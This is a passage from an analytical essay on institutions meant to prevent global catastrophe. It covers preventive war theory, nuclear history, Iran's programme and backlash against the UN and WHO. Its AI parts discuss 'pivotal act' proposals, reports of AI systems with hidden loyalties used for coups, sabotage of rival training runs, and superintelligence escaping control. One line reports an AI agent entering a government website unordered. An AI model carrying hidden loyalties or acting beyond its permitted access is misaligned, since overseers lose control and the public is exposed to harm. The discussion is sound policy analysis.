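The people a secret group acts for also can't check whether it is neutral. Szilard's scheme took sides, and those who knew about it were open about this. Bohr described it as cooperation among laboratories "outside the dictatorship countries". That was a good side to take in 1939. Another group might be just as loyal to one company or one country while believing it served all of humanity.

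A secret group's long-term vision is also hard to guarantee. The group has no elections to distract it, but without a public charter, no court could hold it to its purpose after the founders died. Their successors could change that purpose without the knowledge of the people the group claimed to protect.

### One decisive act with AI

Some AI researchers have proposed that a small group should save the world from dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that even if one team built a powerful AI safely, a less careful team would soon build a dangerous one. The first team would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example was destroying the world's advanced computer chips, though he meant this as a stand-in for some better plan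 and not as a recommendation.

This proposal could avoid the limits that defeated Szilard. His circle needed a government to build a bomb, but a small team with a sufficiently capable AI might not need anyone's help. However, the team would have to be right the first time about both the danger and the AI.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, criticised the idea the same year in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He argued that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out, because a laboratory that intends to impose its will on the world by force gives outsiders a reason to fear it and its own staff a reason to distrust one another. He also pointed out that even if the world has to change drastically to be safe, it doesn't follow that one laboratory should make the change by itself. The laboratory could show governments what its AI can do, help them develop ways of enforcing limits,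 and leave the decision to them.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that governments would respond well to such warnings, since COVID-19 had not led them to ban the riskiest research on viruses. His worry is reasonable, but it supports a secret act only if the team's judgement is more reliable than the governments', and the unilateralist's curse is a strong reason for each team to doubt this. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called for an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI.

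The same abilities would help people who simply wanted power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

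The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Developers might hide loyalties in systems that other institutions, perhaps including the armed forces, then used. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at tasks such as planning and hacking.

AI could therefore make a group's power depend less on its size. In Grimes's model, a group of 100,000 people would have a 97 per cent chance of exposure over ten years, while 100 people using AI to do the same work would have a 0.4 per cent chance. The calculation leaves out the AI systems themselves, which might keep records or refuse illegal orders, but only if somebody had designed them to.

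Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build in such refusals, let independent experts test systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These measures would also hinder a well-meaning team planning a pivotal act. That seems acceptable, because an auditor who found a system secretly loyal to a few people could not reliably tell whether they meant to prevent a catastrophe or take power.

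## How each option could lead to war

Any body that tries to prevent catastrophe risks provoking a war. It has to become stronger than the states it restrains, and those states may prefer to fight while they still have a chance. An AI system with hidden loyalties creates a similar risk. An auditor who found the loyalties could ask the courts to make the developer switch the system off, but a foreign government that learned of the system could not do this and might bomb the data centre before the system was ready.

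### Why a promise may not be enough

War is puzzling even if governments are selfish, because it destroys lives and wealth. Both sides would do better to agree, without fighting, on roughly the terms a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why rational governments might fail to reach such an agreement.

One reason is that governments bluff. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its leaders knew that their army was much better than the Russians thought. The Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

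The other reason is the commitment problem. Two governments may understand each other perfectly and see a deal that both prefer to war. But if one is about to become stronger, it will soon have a reason to break the deal, and nobody can make it keep its word. Its rival may therefore start a preventive war, a war meant to stop another party from becoming more dangerous later.

Fearon argues that a weakening state may go to war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even without invading anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have promised to hold back, but nothing would have forced it to keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German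 leaders much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

### A new authority and a holdout

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for preventive war. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening side will fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is how much the rival's chance of winning a war will rise, and d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy.

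Suppose a group of states creates an authority to control a decisive technology, such as an AI system that designs weapons far faster than any national laboratory, and one large state refuses to join. If they fought today, each side would have a 50 per cent chance of winning. Next year, when the authority controls the technology, the authority's chance will be 90 per cent. A war would destroy a fifth of whatever they are fighting over.

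If the holdout fights now, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting the 80 per cent of the stakes left after a war, so it expects 40 per cent. If the holdout waits, the authority could expect 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8) from a war and would not settle for less. That leaves the holdout at most 28 per cent, so it does better to fight now. In Powell's terms, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than d.

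This is worse for both sides than an even split, which would give each of them 50 per cent instead of the 40 per cent they expect from war. The authority would gladly sign such an agreement today, but the holdout knows that the authority could demand 72 per cent next year.

The condition also shows how large the shift in power has to be before war becomes worthwhile.

| Share of the stakes that war would destroy | Rise in the rival's chance of winning needed for war |
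|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% or more | no rise is large enough |

The last row is reassuring about nuclear powers, since a nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of everything worth having. The first row is worrying because a leader who believes that a few missiles or a computer virus would settle the matter with little loss has a reason to attack over a small shift.

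The authority could reduce the shift by sharing the technology. Fearon notes that European powers used to do something similar. A state that gained territory would let its rivals make gains too, which gave them less reason to attack it. But an authority that exists to keep a technology out of dangerous hands can't share it freely. The authority could also take control more slowly. If its advantage took fifty years to arrive, the holdout could have decades of good terms first, which it would give up by fighting now.

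### Four routes to war

The United Nations is the least likely of the four candidates to provoke a great power, because the permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against them. The one exception began in June 1950, when the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and so could not veto resolutions calling on members to defend South Korea. Forces under American command drove the North Koreans back and then advanced towards the Chinese border. American officials said they had no hostile intentions towards China, but Mao Zedong did not trust them and sent in hundreds of thousands of troops. Historians disagree about how far he acted from fear. The war lasted until 1953 and probably killed more than two million people.

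A world government that some states refused to join would face the problem in the worked example, perhaps long before it became powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands that he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A state with nothing to hide might still turn away a new authority's inspectors because it feared that admitting them would lead to further demands.

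A world government could also come to power through war. Turchin says that even a peaceful plan faces the difficulty of uniting the planet without wars, which he considers one of its main problems, and he warns that a world war could lead to new and more dangerous weapons. Founding a world government this way might therefore cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

Intelligence services can start a war when a target discovers their sabotage, or blames the wrong country for it. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes the second point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers about the race to build AI that can match people at most tasks. A cyberattack, an assassination or a broken machine might leave no proof of who was responsible, whereas everyone would know who had launched a large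 missile attack. In 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A study in 1976 concluded that a fire in the ship's coal bunker was the more likely cause.

AI could make such mistakes more common. Nobody had ordered an attack when OpenAI's agent got into the Australian government website, and there was little danger of war because Australia and the United States are allies. If a Chinese ministry found an American AI agent in its network during a crisis over Taiwan, it might not believe that nobody had ordered an attack.

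A secret group creates a different danger, pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because it thinks an attack on it is about to begin. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Governments are seldom in quite this position, but they come closer when striking first gives a great advantage and they have only minutes to decide.

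A secret group preparing to disable the world's computer chips could lead to war, because it would give no warning and the states it targeted would probably suspect one another first. A missed warning caused an alarm in January 1995, when Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened communications with his commanders before the rocket fell into the sea. The scientists had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

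### Pressing Stalin to disarm

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was nearly a textbook case of an approaching shift in power, because everyone knew it would probably end.

Several prominent people wanted the West to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make the bomb. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged the Western countries to make their demands while only they had atomic weapons. He thought this was the best chance of a settlement without bloodshed.

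Bertrand Russell had the most ambitious aim, because he wanted the pressure to lead to international control of atomic energy and eventually a world government. In 1946 he argued that if the Soviet Union would not cooperate, the West should press it even at the risk of war. After Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan, Russell became blunter, suggesting in late 1948 that "the threat of immediate war" might force the Soviet Union to disarm.

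In 1953 Russell denied that he had supported preventive war, calling the story "a Communist invention". But in a BBC interview in 1959 he said it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He explained that he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. He said he had forgotten his earlier views when he denied them. Some of his defenders stress that he wanted a threat and not an attack. The distinction matters morally, but Stalin might well have refused to give way, and then Russell's policy would have led to either war or a failed bluff.

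Western governments had practical reasons to decline. In 1947 the United States had a few dozen atomic bombs at most and had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops were still in the middle of Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee judged that the Soviet Union would not surrender and that its army could still overrun much of Western Europe.

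American leaders also had moral reasons for rejecting preventive war. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called in August 1950 for a war to compel cooperation for peace, the administration disowned his speech. A week later President Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". Until the Soviet test, the CIA's mistaken forecast had also made it seem that there was no hurry.

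The commitment problem could still lead to war. The outcome fits Powell's condition quite well, because a war would have been terribly destructive and American planners did not expect the bomb to win it. A technology that promised a quick victory with few losses would be a much harder test.

The episode counts heavily against the confidence of those who wanted to force a decision. Russell thought that an arms race would almost certainly end in a nuclear war far worse than a war fought at once. More than 75 years after the first Soviet test, that war has not happened. But this does not show that waiting was safe. John F. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If his guess was roughly right, the world avoided war partly by luck.

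### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper mentions Russell as someone who proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but leaves out the demand he wanted to make first.

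Their argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons fast enough to dominate all the others, perhaps even by defeating their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to behave well. The most likely path to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds a better one. This could also end with nobody in control of the resulting AI, so even the state's allies would have reason to be afraid.

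Rivals would therefore want to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could. Advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, company security is weak, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. A rival state could start by spying, then corrupt a training run or cut off a data centre's power, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it safer, they propose that governments agree on which activities would provoke which response, put data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection.

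The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under this proposal a state would strike first to stop a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a system of preventive attack, although the threat alone is meant to be enough in most cases.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself disputes the premise about nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once with a plan it could never test. The rival could use decoys, move its missiles at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. He thinks even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. That seems right for any AI that people can now describe, though nobody can say much about the limits of a superintelligence. Mueller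 adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain the means to disarm them could still start a war.

Another objection is that governments can't see rivals' AI work clearly enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that they might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and sabotage it needlessly. Spies can count chips and measure electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell what the chips are computing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without the proposal, and that inspections would improve visibility. This is partly true, but a government that has publicly committed itself to a threat will feel pressure to act on doubtful evidence that it might otherwise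 have ignored.

Critics also doubt that anyone can say which activity should trigger an attack. David Abecassis argued that a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a threat can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. However, everyone would notice a national blackout, while automated research can grow gradually inside a company, with no clear point at which it becomes intolerable.

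Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that if the penalty for racing is only the loss of the AI project, a government loses about as much by stopping voluntarily. Even if sabotage would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a government has a 20 per cent chance of winning if it races and none if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that gradual sabotage could still slow a determined rival, push it towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival carried on, other states would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. They may be right, but those stronger measures are very close to war.

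In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that states could sabotage a rival as dependably, or identify an attacker as easily, as nuclear deterrence requires. Hendrycks and Khoja say that identifying the attacker is unnecessary, because the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever carries it out. Their argument addresses deterrence but not the aftermath of an attack, when a country that has lost a data centre worth billions of dollars may retaliate against whichever rival it suspects.

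Newer proposals rely less on attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) advises the United States to make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare to counter whatever weapons its rivals' AI helps them build. It advises against both concentrating on winning the race and slowing it down.

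Protecting data centres conflicts directly with mutual assured AI malfunction, which depends on their staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting them too well could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mutual assured AI malfunction tries to prevent a sudden shift in power by stopping a rival from getting far ahead, while resilience tries to make the rival's lead less decisive. Resilience seems the safer place to start, because a government can protect its power stations and hospitals without deciding whether a foreign laboratory has gone too far. But it would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that had escaped control.

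### The risk of leaving states as they are

Supporters of a stronger authority can point out that the commitment problem exists because nothing above states can enforce their agreements. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Taylor often made sweeping claims, but none of those wars began because somebody was building a world government. An authority that could enforce agreements would remove the problem once it was established, but the period while it was still gaining that power would be dangerous.

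Leaving AI to national competition could also lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways such a war might start and judge the probability low in absolute terms.

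Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is a problem for proposals to give a single body control of the technology. Even if nobody attacked the body while it was being created, it might later attack others to stay in control, as Groves had wanted America to do.

The choice is therefore between two risks of war that come at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving states as they are carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic war each year, while creating a strong authority carries a one-time 20 per cent chance at the start but cuts the annual risk to 0.1 per cent afterwards.

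Over 30 years, the chance of war would be 14 per cent without the authority and 22 per cent with it. Over a century, it would be 39 per cent without the authority and 28 per cent with it. The authority would take about 56 years to make up for the danger of creating it. If its founders could halve the initial risk to 10 per cent, perhaps by sharing some of the technology with the holdouts, this would take about 26 years.

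## How others organise against a controlling body

Counter-mobilisation is an organised response, short of war, by people or governments who feel threatened by a controlling body. A state that fears a new authority can speed up work on its own version of the forbidden technology, hide its laboratories, stop paying its dues or leave. Its voters can also elect politicians who promise to do these things.

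A government counter-mobilises when it tries to make a rule fail or to escape from it, whereas voting against a rule and then obeying it is only disagreement. The line between counter-mobilisation and war is less clear, because a government may answer sabotage with more sabotage.

Each way of organising against a controlling body does different damage. A rival programme adds another dangerous project to the world. Concealment keeps inspectors from finding existing projects. Withdrawal deprives the institution of a member's money and data. Mass political opposition works more slowly, but it can force a government to withdraw and make later governments afraid to rejoin.

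### The reactor at Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Defenders of the raid say it delayed an Iraqi bomb by years, and that the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 might otherwise have faced a nuclear-armed enemy.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and harder technical route to the bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money.

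Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. French engineers and international inspectors could also see the reactor, whereas hardly anyone outside Iraq could see the programme that followed. American intelligence missed most of that programme until after the 1991 war.

The raid's defenders can reply that Saddam would have wanted a bomb eventually and that a ten-year delay was long enough. But it was long enough only because he invaded Kuwait and lost, which nobody in Israel could have planned in 1981.

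Such attacks are fairly rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, found a little over a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without the bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers the period up to 2000, also included attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. They found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States were most likely to attack when they felt highly threatened, especially by a very autocratic government they had already fought.

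This pattern makes the consequences of an attack hard to measure. If states tend to bomb the programmes of their most determined enemies, many of those enemies would have continued anyway, so their later efforts are weak evidence that bombing backfires. The policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes may halt a programme for a time, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

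### Stuxnet

Sabotage may go unnoticed at first, but it can still provoke a reaction once the target discovers it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The worm spread to computers outside the plant, and security researchers discovered it in 2010.

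American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the Stuxnet sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, because Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the same period. By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. It might have had more without Stuxnet, but it did not stop enriching uranium.

Iran also developed the ability to attack computers. American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 machines at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. In a 2013 document that was later leaked, the NSA warned that Iran was learning from attacks on its own systems. Stuxnet gave Iran a motive and a working example, but many countries were training hackers by then, so Iran might have developed this ability anyway.

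### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, so the visit never happened. Seventeen months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026).

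The United States joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven affected facilities that had contained nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, as well as an unfinished reactor. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

Inspections partly resumed that autumn, after the IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures in Cairo. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the agency's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once except an unfinished power station, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. But they could not enter the bombed sites.

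On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides were still exchanging fire in November. Since the second war began, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station.

| | Before the June 2025 attacks | Latest information in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Almost daily | Occasional visits to Bushehr only |
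| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | About 441 kg, nearly all of it verified | Amount and location unverified |
| Damaged nuclear facilities | – | No sign of rebuilding as of October |
| American estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb | 3 to 6 months | 9 months to a year, as of May |

Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the work of enriching it is done by the time it reaches 60 per cent. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that the missing stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

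The best argument for the strikes is that they wrecked plants that Iran has apparently not tried to repair. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said in October that he saw no sign of rebuilding, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The American estimates also imply that the 2025 attacks added three to nine months to the time Iran would need for a bomb. But Slattery, Landay and Banco reported in May that two months of the second war had not lengthened that time further.

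In return for those months, the world lost almost daily inspections. The new estimate is also less reliable than the old one, because the people who made it cannot check where the uranium is.

Western governments blame Iran for this. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States accuse it of stonewalling and point out that the agency sees no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away. Iran had also curtailed the agency's access in February 2021, more than four years before the strikes. Iran replies that it can't accept normal inspections while under threat of attack. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action twice followed findings by the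 agency.

Iran was already hiding things before the bombing. But inspectors were still working at its main enrichment plants until the attack began, and they have not been back to those plants since.

Iran might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it promised not to build nuclear weapons. Members of parliament have drafted bills to leave, arguing that membership failed to protect Iran's nuclear sites. In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, one of them asks why the West should object when the United States has left more than 60 international organisations and conventions. On 23 November 2026 the head of parliament's security committee said parliament would pass a bill as soon as the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026).

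Officials still say that Iran will not build a bomb, and there is no public proof that it has started. The evidence so far shows concealment and partial withdrawal rather than a faster weapons programme. But North Korea, the only state to announce that it was leaving the treaty, did so in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the referral, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Either country could veto any new punishment.

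### The American reaction against world federation

Iran was resisting bombs and sanctions, but people also organise against bodies that can compel very little.

World federation was briefly respectable in American politics. In 1949 more than 100 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make it a goal of US foreign policy, and about twenty state legislatures had passed similar ones. Then the Korean War began, fear of communism grew, and veterans' and patriotic groups campaigned against the idea. Many of the states repealed their resolutions. In 1952 Congress barred the State Department from funding any international organisation that promoted "one world government".

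Senator John Bricker of Ohio wanted to go further, and from 1951 he proposed amending the American constitution so that treaties could not override it or become domestic law without separate legislation. Some of his supporters had a serious legal worry, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1920 that a treaty could let Congress regulate matters the constitution otherwise left to the states. Others feared that UN human rights treaties would be used against racial segregation.

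President Eisenhower opposed the Bricker Amendment. In February 1954 the Senate voted 60 to 31 for a weaker version, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. Bricker's campaign still achieved much of its aim, because the administration had promised in 1953 not to join the human rights treaties the UN was drafting. The United States did not ratify the convention against genocide until 1988.

The UN could hardly have threatened American government at the time. Its Commission on Human Rights had declared in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints. Bricker's supporters mostly feared what future treaties might do.

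### The campaign against the World Health Organization

After COVID-19, governments negotiated a pandemic agreement to improve disease monitoring and share vaccines more fairly. Opponents claimed that it would let the WHO impose lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. The WHO's director, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called such claims "fake news" in 2023, but they continued. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden not to support the agreement.

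Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The text expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. It binds only countries that ratify it, and none could sign until governments had agreed an annex on sharing germ samples and the benefits that come from them.

The United States had taken no part in the final talks. In July 2025 it also rejected changes to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and handling outbreaks, saying they threatened American sovereignty. The regulations let countries reject changes, so the United States was using a protection of sovereignty that it said was missing. Its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. Argentina had announced that it would leave too, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

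Critics of the WHO had some real grievances. In January 2020 it repeated a Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of the coronavirus spreading between people, and it was slow to accept how easily the virus spread through the air. National governments can also use its advice, though it is not binding, to justify lockdowns that voters dislike. But these are reasons to reform the WHO, and countries that leave have less influence over reform.

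In *Problems of Peaceful Change*, Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017) connect hostility to global institutions with a wider populist nationalism, which wins support from people who have not benefited from globalisation. They would respond by making the UN stronger and more democratic, with a parliament elected by the world's people. This might satisfy people who dislike unelected officials, but it would probably have alarmed Bricker's supporters even more, since foreigners could have outvoted them.

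An institution's legal powers are therefore a poor guide to the opposition it will meet. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for airlines worldwide, yet most voters have never heard of it. The UN and the WHO met mass opposition when their work involved race, medical treatment and people's freedom to leave home. A body that policed biology or AI would often deal with similarly personal matters.

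### How secrecy discredits open bodies

Some of the opposition comes from people who think a hidden group already controls the world. In 2013 the American firm Public Policy Polling asked voters whether "a secretive power elite with a globalist agenda" was plotting to rule through an authoritarian world government. Twenty-eight per cent said yes and 25 per cent weren't sure. One poll is a rough measure, and some answers may not have been sincere, since 4 per cent of them also said that lizard people controlled society. But if only half of those who said yes meant it, they would still make up about one American voter in seven.

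The WHO publishes its budget and debates its rules in public, but this does not reassure people who think its officials are a front for somebody else. Real secret operations make that suspicion harder to dismiss. Cord Meyer, the first president of the United World Federalists, joined the CIA in 1951 and later ran the division that secretly funded student groups, trade unions and magazines. When journalists exposed this in 1967, foreigners had good reason to wonder which other seemingly independent American organisations were working for the government. Someone could easily come to think that world federalism was a CIA plot, though Meyer's career doesn't show that it was.

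The same thing happened to weapons inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent a special commission to Iraq to find and destroy its banned weapons. Iraq complained that the inspectors were spying. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept UN inspectors out for almost four years. Their absence helps explain why American analysts had so little reliable evidence for their 2002 estimate.

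Iran made a similar complaint in November 2026 about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear work. It said the money could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy. Grossi told Iran that the IAEA would try to protect confidential information. Iran may be looking for an excuse, but what happened in Iraq makes its complaint believable.

### What might reduce the reaction

A controlling body could try to reduce resistance by seeking the consent of those it controls, applying the same limits to everyone, restricting its own powers, and letting outsiders check that it stays within them.

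The case of Argentina and Brazil supports basing inspections on consent and reciprocity. Both countries had secretly worked on enriching uranium, and Brazil had long refused to join the NPT because the treaty favoured the existing nuclear powers. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear facilities. Both had joined the NPT by 1998. However, civilian governments had already replaced military ones in both countries and their rivalry had cooled before the inspections began, so the inspections may have been partly a result of trust rather than a cause of it.

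Reciprocity also helps to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran broke down. Iran had accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Iran might have cheated later anyway, but it had much less reason to comply once it had lost the relief it was promised.

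The evidence that narrowing an institution's powers reduces opposition is mixed. In the surveys by Ghassim and Pauli, a world government limited to global issues was much more popular than an unspecified one. The pandemic agreement expressly ruled out the powers people feared most, but many opponents did not believe it. A written limit may reassure people who have no strong opinion without persuading those who already distrust the institution.

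Limits on a controlling body are more convincing when the people it controls can check them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can examine inspectors' equipment and cover up unrelated secrets before the inspectors enter a building. Inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants under these rules without provoking a general revolt. This is encouraging, although most of those companies had nothing to hide and no government was threatening to bomb them.

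None of these cases was a controlled experiment, but reciprocity has the best support, because Iran's behaviour changed after the other side stopped keeping its promises. Reciprocity is also the hardest feature to combine with limiting a dangerous technology to a few actors.

### The resistance each candidate would meet

The United Nations is most likely to face withdrawal, unpaid dues and campaigns about national sovereignty. Governments can also refuse to take part from the start, as the United States did by rejecting global governance of AI. These reactions can cripple an agency, but they seldom make the world more dangerous than it would be without the agency. A government that leaves can return, as the United States did with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, in 2003 and again in 2023.

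A world government would probably face every form of resistance, and each would be more stubborn. If it did not allow members to leave, people who wanted to withdraw would have to become secessionists. States that expected to lose their weapons might hide some first. Promising to use its powers sparingly would not be enough to reduce this resistance, because the Bricker campaign shows that people will organise against powers an institution does not yet have.

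The targets of intelligence services mainly respond by hiding their work and starting rival programmes. They usually can't vote against a service or withdraw from it, so they bury their factories, hunt for spies and copy the methods used against them. Ordinary citizens rarely organise against a foreign agency they can't see, but they may turn on vaccinators or inspectors they suspect of working for it.

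A secret group would meet no organised opposition while nobody knew about it. But outsiders might still respond to signs of its work, as Flyorov did when he noticed the missing physics papers. If the group were exposed, people wouldn't know how many others existed. They might take out their anger on the scientists and institutions they could find, including some that had done nothing secret.

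## Dividing the work among several bodies

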